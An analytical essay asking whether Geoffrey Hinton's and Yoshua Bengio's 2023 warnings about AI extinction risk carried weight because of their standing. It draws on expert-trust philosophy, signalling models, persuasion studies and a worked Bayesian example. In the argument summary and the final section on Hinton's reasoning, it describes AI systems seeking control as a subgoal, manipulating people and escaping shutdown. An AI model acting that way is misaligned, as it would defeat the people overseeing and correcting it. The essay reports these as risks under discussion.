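# The 2023 AI Risk Warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Whether Their Standing Made Extinction Risk Credible

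## The three prizewinners and the claim about their influence

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence possible, warned publicly that the technology could endanger humanity. Four years earlier they had received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, together with Yann LeCun, who thought the warning was absurd. A common account holds that Hinton and Bengio made it respectable to worry about human extinction from AI. According to this account, journalists and officials mostly dismissed the same worry when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk voiced it in 2014 and 2015, but took it seriously once people who had built the technology shared it. This is plausible, but many other things happened in AI in 2023 that could also have changed their minds.

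### The prize and the work behind it

The Turing Award is an annual prize from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. It comes with $1 million, which Google puts up, and people in the field often call it the Nobel Prize of computing. In March 2019 ACM (2019) gave the 2018 award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep neural networks. (Hinton's actual Nobel Prize, in physics, came in 2024 and so played no part in how people heard him in 2023.)

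Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer has written out. In deep learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that lets the computer find patterns in examples. The computer learns through an artificial neural network, which is made of simple computing elements, or "neurons", arranged in layers and joined by connections. A network with many layers is called "deep". Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. To train a network to recognise cats, an engineer feeds it photographs, compares its output with the right labels, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. After enough examples, the weights hold patterns that nobody put there by hand.

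Hinton's best-known contribution is to backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's weights. It measures the error at the network's output and passes it backwards through the layers, so that every weight can change to reduce it. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained this way develops its own internal representations of the data. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detector across an image, and in the late 1980s became the first to train one on handwritten digits. Bengio's landmark 2000 paper represented the meanings of words as patterns of numbers, and Bengio's group later introduced a form of "attention", a mechanism that improved machine translation. Attention is also central to the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, so the chatbots of 2023 draw closely on the prizewinners' research.

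For most of this time they were outsiders. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, a profile from the month of the prize ceremony, describes a field that had dismissed neural networks after a critical book in 1969. Hinton recalled that colleagues "thought I was just completely crazy". Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, and almost halved the error rate. In the same 2019 profile, Hinton worried about autonomous weapons and LeCun about government surveillance, while Bengio thought human-level AI might take "a very long time". None of them brought up extinction. Hinton and Bengio had their standing by 2019 at the latest and gave their warnings in 2023, so the prize alone cannot explain why attention rose when it did.

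The nickname "godfathers" is a little older than the award, though it is often traced to it. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, says that the three acquired it by winning. But on the day of the announcement BNN Bloomberg (2019) wrote that people already often called them the "Godfathers of Deep Learning", and Vanian (2019) used the phrase in a headline the following week, *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*. By 2023 reporters had extended the nickname to the whole of AI and often applied it to one man. Cade Metz (2023) broke the news of Hinton's resignation in a New York Times story titled *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Politicians used the label too. At a Senate hearing that July, the chair welcomed Bengio as one of the godfathers of AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). For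 a reader who has never heard of backpropagation, the label stands in for a full list of credentials, but LeCun has an equal claim to it.

At the start of 2023, Hinton was a part-time vice president and engineering fellow at Google and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, notes that Bengio was the only one of the three who never took a job with a tech giant, although the 2019 profile lists him as an adviser to Microsoft. These posts matter because listeners use them as credibility signals. A credibility signal is a fact about who is speaking, and what they give up by speaking, that gives listeners a reason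 to believe a claim they cannot check themselves. A prize is one such fact, and a resignation may be another.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk here means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and is later ruined. If people survived under machines they could never again overrule, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. The philosopher Hilary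 Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early, since the heat death of the universe will eventually cause it anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, raised "loss of control of our civilization" but did not use the word "extinction". The one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used it two months later. A researcher who searches 2023 newspapers for "extinction" will therefore find different coverage from one who searches for "existential".

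The basic argument for concern starts with how these systems are made. Engineers train them without specifying what goes on inside them, so it is hard to predict exactly how they will behave, as the journalist Robert Wright (2026) explains. The systems also keep getting more capable, and Hinton argues in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that digital intelligence may have an advantage over the biological kind. If machines come to plan and persuade better than people do, and some of them pursue ends nobody intended, people might no longer be able to correct them or switch them off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the Senate how humans could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023). LeCun rejects several steps of this argument.

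### The events of 2023

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute puts this date on the pause letter, which Bengio signs on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).
- 1 May: Metz reports that Hinton is leaving Google.
- 16 May: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee opens its "Oversight of AI" hearings, as Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023) recounts.
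- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announces the CAIS statement, with Hinton and Bengio as the first names.
- 13 June: LeCun, at a press event in Paris, calls the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reports.
- 25 July: Bengio testifies before the same Senate subcommittee.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where, by the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agree on a declaration.

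In June, MIT Technology Review's newsletter, as quoted by the website OODA Loop, remarked that public talk about AI had gone in half a year from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction, and that a once extreme view now had the attention of world leaders. On the day of the CAIS statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) observed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that extinction risk had gone mainstream, and that both 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The CAIS statement cannot have caused any of that. Hinton's resignation four weeks earlier might have contributed, and so might Bengio's signature in March.

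### The credibility explanation

According to the credibility explanation, journalists and officials took extinction risk seriously in 2023 because of Hinton's and Bengio's standing. The explanation is false if the same warnings would have had the same effect coming from any competent engineer, however much the warnings mattered. People can take a risk seriously without believing in it. A reporter does so by covering the risk as a subject instead of a joke, and an official does so by giving it time, money or a place in a policy document.

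People usually suppose that the prizewinners' influence came from making it acceptable for others to voice concern. According to the preamble to the CAIS statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the statement was meant to overcome this. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post about the statement, thinks it worked, making existential risk thinkable as ChatGPT had done for very capable AI. The commenter gives talks to officials and business leaders and nearly always shows them a slide of selected signatories. This is useful evidence of what an advocate believes will persuade officials, but little evidence of whether they were persuaded, or by which names.

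Testing the explanation requires splitting it into three claims about particular people. Two are about the journalists and officials it names, and the third is about the public, whom the popular version of the story usually includes as well.

Content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of what texts say, can check the claim that the warnings changed what journalists wrote. The results would support the claim if coverage of extinction risk rose after 1 May faster than it had already been rising, if articles introduced the risk through the two men's credentials, and if the tone became less mocking than in earlier years. They would weaken it if the rise was well under way before either man spoke, or if reporters mostly built their stories around somebody else. Frequent quotation would not settle the question either way, because prizewinners who contradict each other interest readers,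 and an editor can cover the dispute without finding the danger any more credible than before.

The claim that the warnings changed what officials did can be tested by process tracing, which looks for the documents and sequence of events that a causal claim about a single case predicts. Supporting evidence would include speeches and policy papers that cite Hinton or Bengio, meetings with them shortly before a decision, and drafts to which a passage on extinction was added afterwards. Initiatives that officials had planned before the warnings, or that followed someone else's advice, would count against the claim. On 3 May, two days after the news of Hinton's resignation, O'Brien saw "plenty of signs that governments are listening" and gave as examples a White House meeting with company heads the next day and the European Union's push to finish its AI rules. But the European negotiations had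 begun before Hinton resigned, and the White House meeting probably had little to do with his resignation either.

Part of the claim is that the warnings changed what the public believed. The best evidence would be a survey experiment that randomly assigned people different texts. If a warning under Hinton's name and title raised concern more than the same warning from an unknown author, standing would have an effect of its own. If the two versions did equally well, or if adding LeCun's dissent erased the gain, the result would count against this part of the claim. Ordinary polls are weaker evidence because they depend on comparing opinion before and after the warnings. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The public was therefore worried before the CAIS statement appeared, but the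 release gives no date for the poll, which may have been taken before or after Hinton's resignation.

Each of these tests also has to separate the two scientists' influence from three other causes at work in the same months. The first is direct use of ChatGPT and its rivals. In the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), Sarah Myers West of the institute, a research nonprofit, said that AI had been largely invisible until people could interact with it, and that doing so had a "visceral effect". Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile history of that year's "AI panic", describes a contest of headlines that grew from a reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February. The second cause is the heads of the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told an interviewer early in the year that the bad case was "lights-out for all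 of us". When the CAIS statement came out, Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, credited it to industry leaders, and DW's headline spoke of executives. The third cause is years of groundwork by safety organisations. Bostrom coined the term existential risk in 2002 and founded a research institute at Oxford in 2005, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Fast Company Middle East describes how effective altruists, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, had taken up the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI extinction risk by 2022. All of these came together at a Senate hearing on 25 July, where the witnesses were Bengio, Russell, who had spent years on the control problem, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The chair began by recalling an earlier hearing that had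 opened with a cloned voice reading words by ChatGPT, and told the witnesses that their testimony "reinforced" fears which constituents already had.

ChatGPT is the hardest of these to account for, because it also influenced the scientists. According to O'Brien, Hinton had only recently changed his mind about how well such systems reason, and chatbots like ChatGPT had prompted the concerns he and Bengio shared. The same product could therefore have separately alarmed the two laureates, the reporters who interviewed them and the senators who invited them. The warnings and the headlines would then have increased together even if nobody in the Senate or the newsrooms cared who had won the Turing Award.

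## When a warning from an insider counts as evidence

Few of the reporters and senators who heard the 2023 warnings could judge for themselves whether a neural network might one day escape human control. They had to decide whom to believe, and the three people who had shared a prize for the technology disagreed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-experts problem. A layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other, has no opinion on the subject that they trust, and wants to know whether one expert deserves more belief. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that anyone who relies on an expert does so blindly, but Goldman thinks this is too gloomy. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, and a layperson can sometimes find out comparable things about scientists.

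### What a layperson can go on

Goldman names five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. They can still watch how the experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. People seem to reason roughly this way. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, in the journal *Current Research in Social Psychology*, found that good arguments changed attitudes partly by making their source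 seem more expert, and that this tended to happen more among readers who rated their own expertise as low. This complicates the credibility explanation, which supposes that reporters find an argument convincing because they think highly of the scientist, since they may think highly of the scientist because the argument sounds good.

Goldman considers credentials a form of agreement among experts. The people who award them vouch that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The Turing Award is about the strongest appraisal of this kind in computing. It might give a layperson a reason to trust Hinton over an unknown engineer, but not over LeCun, who holds the same award.

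On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, since an interest can distort what a sincere person believes. A bias shared by a whole field is worse for laypeople, because every additional expert repeats it. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and outsiders will struggle to notice. In *Making Sense of Science*, the journalist Cornelia Dean describes nuclear engineers in the opposite position, who would have risked putting themselves out of business by admitting doubts about any part of nuclear power. Dean does not think they lied, but reassurance from people in that position is weak evidence of safety.

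Goldman says that track records may be the best evidence of all, although it is not obvious how someone who cannot judge a field could score predictions in it. He answers with the example of a solar eclipse predicted over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether the prediction is true, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something other people don't. Laypeople can check the success of deep learning in the same way, because they can see that neural networks work without reading a paper on them, but LeCun bet on neural networks too. Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction if it came true, so a layperson can only check predictions about the steps along the way.

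### Advice that goes against the adviser's interest

Of the five, a speaker's interests are the easiest for an outsider to learn about, and they can raise the speaker's credibility as well as lower it. A statement against interest harms the speaker's own finances, reputation or life's work, so it is harder to explain as self-serving.

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker would use imperfect advice. He found, surprisingly, that in some reasonable circumstances it makes sense to seek out advisers who share one's own leaning. Myers (1998) applies the model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* and explains why. If an adviser who usually favours a course of action opposes it, the leader learns that something is badly wrong, which a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

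Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert with a model simple enough to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a project has an unknown effect, equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to +10. The adviser knows the effect but can say only "go ahead" or "don't". A neutral adviser says "don't" whenever the effect is negative, so on hearing it the policy maker should expect an effect of −5. An enthusiast who would get 8 units of private benefit from the project says "go ahead" unless the effect is worse than −8. The policy maker should therefore expect an effect of just +1 when the enthusiast says "go ahead", but −9 when the enthusiast says "don't", which is much worse than the −5 implied by a neutral adviser's objection. However, the enthusiast objects only one time in ten. An enthusiast with a private benefit above 10 would always recommend the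 project, so the policy maker would learn nothing from the advice.

Someone who has spent a career building neural networks resembles the enthusiast. We expect them to favour AI, so we learn little from their praise and a lot from their alarm. But the model assumes that the policy maker knows which way the adviser leans, and this is less clear with AI. Saying that your invention could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. A chief executive may profit from that impression, and a scientist may be flattered by it. We therefore have to establish, for each speaker, whether the warning went against their interest.

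Letterie and Swank also consider a policy maker who needs parliament's approval and so has a reason to pick an adviser closer to the doubters' views, to win them over. An official who quotes a prizewinner may likewise have already decided and be looking for someone others will believe.

People can also gain credibility by giving something up. In *Promises, Promises*, the economist Dani Rodrik (1988) considers one government that wants to reform and another that only pretends to, because reform is a condition of foreign aid. Since investors can't tell them apart by their announcements, Rodrik argues, the sincere government may have to show its intentions by going much further than it would otherwise have chosen. Economists call this costly signalling. Hinton's resignation from a well-paid post to speak freely looks like an example.

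Political scientists and economists have applied related reasoning to Richard Nixon, the anti-communist American president who opened relations with China. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) identify conditions in which a governing party's chances of re-election improve as its proposal becomes less typical of the party. In their model, voters know less than the government about the state of the world and are unsure of the government's ideology. When a hawk proposes peace, ideology is presumably not the reason, so voters can infer that circumstances favour peace.

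Making a personal sacrifice to give a warning is good evidence of sincerity, but people have given up careers for false beliefs. The persuasion experiments of the 1970s separated the question of whether a speaker is sincere from the question of whether the speaker is right.

### Experiments on unexpected speakers

*Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, describes a 1966 study by the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement and was highly persuasive. The criminal had no prestige, so the most likely reason for this is that the message went against the criminal's own interest.

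*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken on the reasoning behind such effects. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the local river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech supporting the environmental side. Some participants learned whether the lawyer had previously worked with industry or with environmental interests. Some learned whether the audience was made up of company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

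If the lawyer had an environmentalist past, participants thought the speech was sincere but doubted that the lawyer saw the facts accurately, which the experimenters called a knowledge bias. If the lawyer was addressing environmentalists, participants suspected flattery, which the experimenters called a reporting bias. In both cases the speech was less persuasive than when the lawyer's past or audience gave participants reason to expect the opposite position. Participants then reasoned that the facts probably explained the speech, since neither the lawyer's background nor the audience could.

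Resigning from a company reduces reporting bias, because it removes one reason to shade the truth in public, but it doesn't show that the person who left understands the danger correctly. A career spent on neural networks might make someone too optimistic about AI, which would make a warning from them more striking, or it might make them overrate what their invention can do.

The effect was weaker in Wood's follow-up, in which 288 female psychology students read two interviews with a student called Jim. In the first, Jim took a strong position for or against unlimited free speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always disagreeing with the reader. When his position on pornography did not fit his earlier views, readers thought him less biased and attributed his opinion more to the facts. Wood concludes that he also persuaded them more, but writes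 the reverse in one sentence of the results. The overall difference in opinion change was only marginally significant, and neither the expected nor the unexpected position was reliably more or less persuasive than a control in which readers did not know Jim's earlier views. Readers of the unexpected message also remembered fewer of its arguments. Wood attributes this to their paying less attention to what Jim said once they had good reason to trust him.

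The wider literature is also mixed, and Wood notes that earlier experiments did not always find the predicted effect. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source could help, hinder or make no difference, and that the listener's initial opinion was an important factor. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, told some readers that they would later discuss the topic. Those readers changed their minds more when a message contained six arguments than when it contained two, and whether they liked the speaker made no difference. Chaiken tested likability rather than expertise, but the result suggests that an official who expects to defend a policy in public may attend to the argument more than a casual newspaper reader does. Source effects can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951),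 in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted what untrustworthy sources told them, then gradually separated the message from its source and came to accept it.

So the psychology experiments give the credibility explanation modest support at best. Most of them concerned issues that mattered little to the participants. Later experiments that used warnings about AI test the explanation more directly.

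### A worked example

How far a warning should shift a sensible listener's beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate the actual risk. Suppose a listener initially puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 2 percent, and thinks a given insider would issue a public warning with probability 0.30 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.05, or 6.

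To update, the listener converts the starting probability to odds of 2 to 98 and multiplies the first number by the ratio, which gives new odds of 12 to 98. Since 12 divided by 110 is 0.109, the warning raises the probability to about 11 percent. The listener should still think extinction unlikely, but a risk one might have ignored is now worth looking into.

Now suppose the warning comes from someone who gains by it, and who would speak up with probability 0.90 if the danger were real and 0.75 if it were not. The ratio is 1.2, so the listener's estimate of the danger rises from 2 percent to about 2.4 percent. A loud and frequent warning can carry almost no information, because the listener would probably have heard it even if there were no danger. The ratio can even fall below 1. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*,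 describe situations in which negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion. Similarly, a listener who suspected a campaign of deception could become less worried about AI after hearing a warning.

A second insider then agrees with the first. If the two reached their conclusions independently, the listener multiplies by 6 again, which gives odds of 72 to 98 and a probability of about 42 percent. But they may have read the same papers, used the same chatbots and talked to each other. Goldman shows how to handle this. Call the danger D and the two experts X and Y. The combined ratio is then

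Warnings from two insiders, X and Y, are evidence of a danger, D, if they are more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. The strength of their combined evidence is P(X warns | D) / P(X warns | not D) × P(Y warns | X warns, D) / P(Y warns | X warns, not D). The second ratio takes X's warning as given because the two warnings may not be independent.

The upright bar means "given that". Y's agreement therefore adds evidence only if Y would be more likely to join X in a true alarm than in a false one. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their chance of agreeing is 1 in both cases, so the second fraction is 1 and a thousand of them add nothing. Someone who follows X 40 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds evidence by investigating separately,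 or by testing X's reasons in a way that could expose a mistake.

Warnings from two colleagues who share evidence and friends are only partly independent. Suppose that, once the first has warned, the second would also warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. The second warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 11 percent to between 15 and 16 percent, far below the 42 percent that an independent warning would produce.

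Finally, an equally qualified peer might deny that the danger is real. If this denial is half as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the ratio is 0.5. After one warning, the denial lowers the listener's estimate from 11 percent to about 6 percent. After two connected warnings, it lowers the estimate to about 8 percent.

| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
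|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| A warning from someone who gains by it | 1.2 | 2.4 to 98 | 2.4% |
| A warning from one insider | 6 | 12 to 98 | 11% |
| One insider, then an independent second | 6 × 6 | 72 to 98 | 42% |
| One insider, then a connected second | 6 × 1.5 | 18 to 98 | 15.5% |
| One insider, then a dissenting peer | 6 × 0.5 | 6 to 98 | 6% |
| Two connected insiders, then a dissenting peer | 6 × 1.5 × 0.5 | 9 to 98 | 8% |

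These results depend heavily on the rate of false alarms, which the listener has little way of knowing. If insiders warn of unreal dangers 10 percent of the time instead of 5, the first ratio drops to 3, and a single warning raises the listener's estimate to only 6 percent. How the listener came to hear from the insider also matters. Suppose twenty insiders decide independently, and newspapers interview any who are worried. At the 5 percent rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will warn of an unreal danger. Learning only that at least one insider is worried therefore has a ratio of about 1.6 and raises the estimate from 2 percent to about 3. The 2018 laureates are less open to this problem, as long as the listener counts all three, including LeCun, because ACM chose them years before anyone knew which of them would worry.

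Real listeners probably don't reason like this. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) paid people to guess whether a hidden state was green or orange after consulting one of two computerised sources with opposite biases. In one version of the task, each source could give false reports in only one direction. The source that leaned towards green always reported green when the state was green, and sometimes reported green when it was orange. An orange report from that source was therefore a statement against interest that could never be a false alarm. The participants could see exactly how each source was biased and had no stake in either colour, yet those who picked the source that leaned towards their existing belief were as common as those who chose well. Charness and colleagues also point to earlier research in which many people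 ignored correlation between sources. Someone who did that here would count Hinton and Bengio as two independent witnesses and end up far too alarmed.

### Whether builders can judge a catastrophe

The example also assumes that the insider is an expert on the question, which many critics would deny because knowing how to build neural networks does not make someone good at forecasting social catastrophe. Goldman's definition of expertise supports them, since it requires an expert to have many true beliefs in a domain and the ability to apply them to new questions in that domain. An astronomer can predict when an eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but has no special insight into whether drivers will crash while looking at it. If extinction is a question about armies, economies, diseases and governments, then a computer scientist who discusses it is an amateur, even if well-read and famous.

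A warning about AI rests on several claims, and at least one of them falls within the expertise of the people who build it. That claim concerns how capable these systems will become, whether present methods will keep improving them, and how much engineers understand of what goes on inside them. Social scientists cannot work this out from history. The builders' opinion on this point matters a great deal, because most of the case for extinction risk would fail if it were clear that neural networks would never plan or persuade better than people.

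AI capabilities are only one part of the argument. The listener's 2 percent could be the product of a 20 percent chance that AI systems will come to outperform people at planning and persuasion, and a 10 percent chance that such systems, if they arrive, will cause extinction. If the insider's warning, with its ratio of 6, bears only on capabilities, it raises the odds of such systems from 20 to 80 to 120 to 80, or a 60 percent chance. Multiplying by the unchanged 10 percent gives a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with 11 percent in the earlier calculation. Even a listener who became certain that such systems were coming could not go above 10 percent without evidence about what happens after they arrive.

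Some of that evidence is also technical, because people who train networks know more than most about whether engineers can give a system the aims they intend and correct it if they fail. They have no such advantage in judging whether a system with the wrong aims could defeat every human attempt to stop it, which depends on security, biology and politics. Even within their own field, building something is a different skill from predicting when it will improve. Bengio thought in 2019 that human-level AI might take a very long time, but four years later he signed the pause letter.

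Perhaps nobody is an expert on the remaining questions. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert must know a substantial body of truths about the main questions in a domain, and no one has observed an AI permanently escaping human control. In his weaker sense, an expert is someone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and arguments. By that standard, the researchers and philosophers who had spent years on the control problem had a better claim to expertise than a prizewinner who had recently become worried, even though few reporters would have recognised their names. A rational listener would have asked the builders about capabilities, and these specialists and their critics about what might follow.

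Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, separate issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle come to agree, from issues that depend on values, where they could not. An unlikely messenger is persuasive because listeners infer that the messenger knows something. But whether to halt the training of powerful systems for six months is partly a question of how much progress to give up for how much safety, and on that question a Turing Award winner's preference counts for no more than anyone else's.

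## What Hinton and Bengio said in 2023 and what it cost them

Hinton and Bengio had both talked publicly about dangerous AI years before 2023. Those earlier remarks matter in weighing the 2023 warnings, because we learn more from an expert who changes their mind than from one who has been worried all along.

### Their views in 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom also spoke, a year after publishing *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the danger of machines that outthink people. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes their conversation as the meeting ended. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom had complained earlier that people saw no need to work on the problem of control because they either thought it was hopeless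 or expected it to solve itself. When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he then did the research. Hinton said he could offer the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton replied that this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton, then 67, already held one of the main premises of his 2023 warning, but he didn't expect it to matter soon because 2070 was 55 years away.

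Bengio was more dismissive. In a January 2016 interview for MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about the fears of Musk and Hawking, and in particular whether an AI might begin to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that AI did not work like that. A system had to learn from millions of examples, and it improved "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". He used to think the field deserved the name "artificial stupidity". He agreed that society should discuss where AI was heading, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

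Both men later changed their minds about timing, but Bengio's overall view changed more. Hinton already doubted that people could control something smarter than themselves, whereas Bengio had thought that people who feared this misunderstood the technology.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was still working for Google when CBS published an interview with him on 25 March 2023. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". Until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now he thought it might take 20 or less, and he would no longer completely rule out five. Much of his concern was about governments. He thought Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them.

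Metz's story appeared in the New York Times five weeks later. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton had told Google in March that he was leaving, although other accounts give the month as April. He told Metz that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and that part of him regretted his life's work. He feared that systems would learn unexpected behaviour from the huge amounts of data they analyse, and that companies would let them write computer code and run it. He thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which pushed the companies into a race that might be impossible to stop.

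The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter that the story implied he had left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. Some of Google's own staff had been more critical. Popular Science mentions a Bloomberg report from the month before in which employees complained of ethical lapses in the company's AI work.

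The correction affects what listeners should have inferred from the resignation. Hinton based his warning on general features of neural networks, which specialists elsewhere could assess for themselves. He did not claim to have seen something at Google that outsiders hadn't, as we suspect when a whistleblower leaves a company.

Hinton had already told CBS on 25 March that AI might conceivably wipe out humanity, and he held the same prize then as on 1 May. If far more people listened in May, the prize alone cannot explain the difference. They may have responded to his resignation, to the New York Times, or to a blunter message.

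### Hinton's reasons

Two days after the story appeared, Hinton explained himself at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference. Brown reports the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton's main technical point was that an engineer can run many identical copies of a digital network, give each one different data, and combine the resulting changes to the weights, so that every copy gains what any of them has learned. This works because the network keeps its knowledge in its weights. People cannot share knowledge this way, so a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics slowly, to someone who may not follow.

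Hinton told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that he came to this view at the beginning of 2023, while trying to make AI use less energy. According to Joshua Rothman's New Yorker profile of November 2023, which Chip Scanlan reprints with Rothman's comments, Hinton wanted to build chips in which the strength of each connection was a physical property of the hardware, as it is in a brain. Such a machine might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt, but nobody could copy what it had learned onto another machine, so each one would "have to go to school". Hinton called this mortal computing. He came to think that ordinary digital networks might be the more powerful kind of intelligence, because they could share and preserve what they learned.

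The newer models also reasoned better than he had expected. At EmTech he said that they had far fewer connections than a human brain but held about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He had told Metz that what was going on inside them might be "actually a lot better" than what goes on in the brain. According to Rothman's profile, ChatGPT astonished Hinton when he asked it to explain the joke in his reply to a Fox News interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron". It first suggested that he meant Fox was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

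Hinton thought the danger came from subgoals. An effective system has to be able to set its own intermediate goals, and getting more control helps with almost any larger goal, so a capable system may seek control even though nobody asked it to. It would not need a robot body, because it could manipulate people into acting for it, having read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Hinton had no solution.

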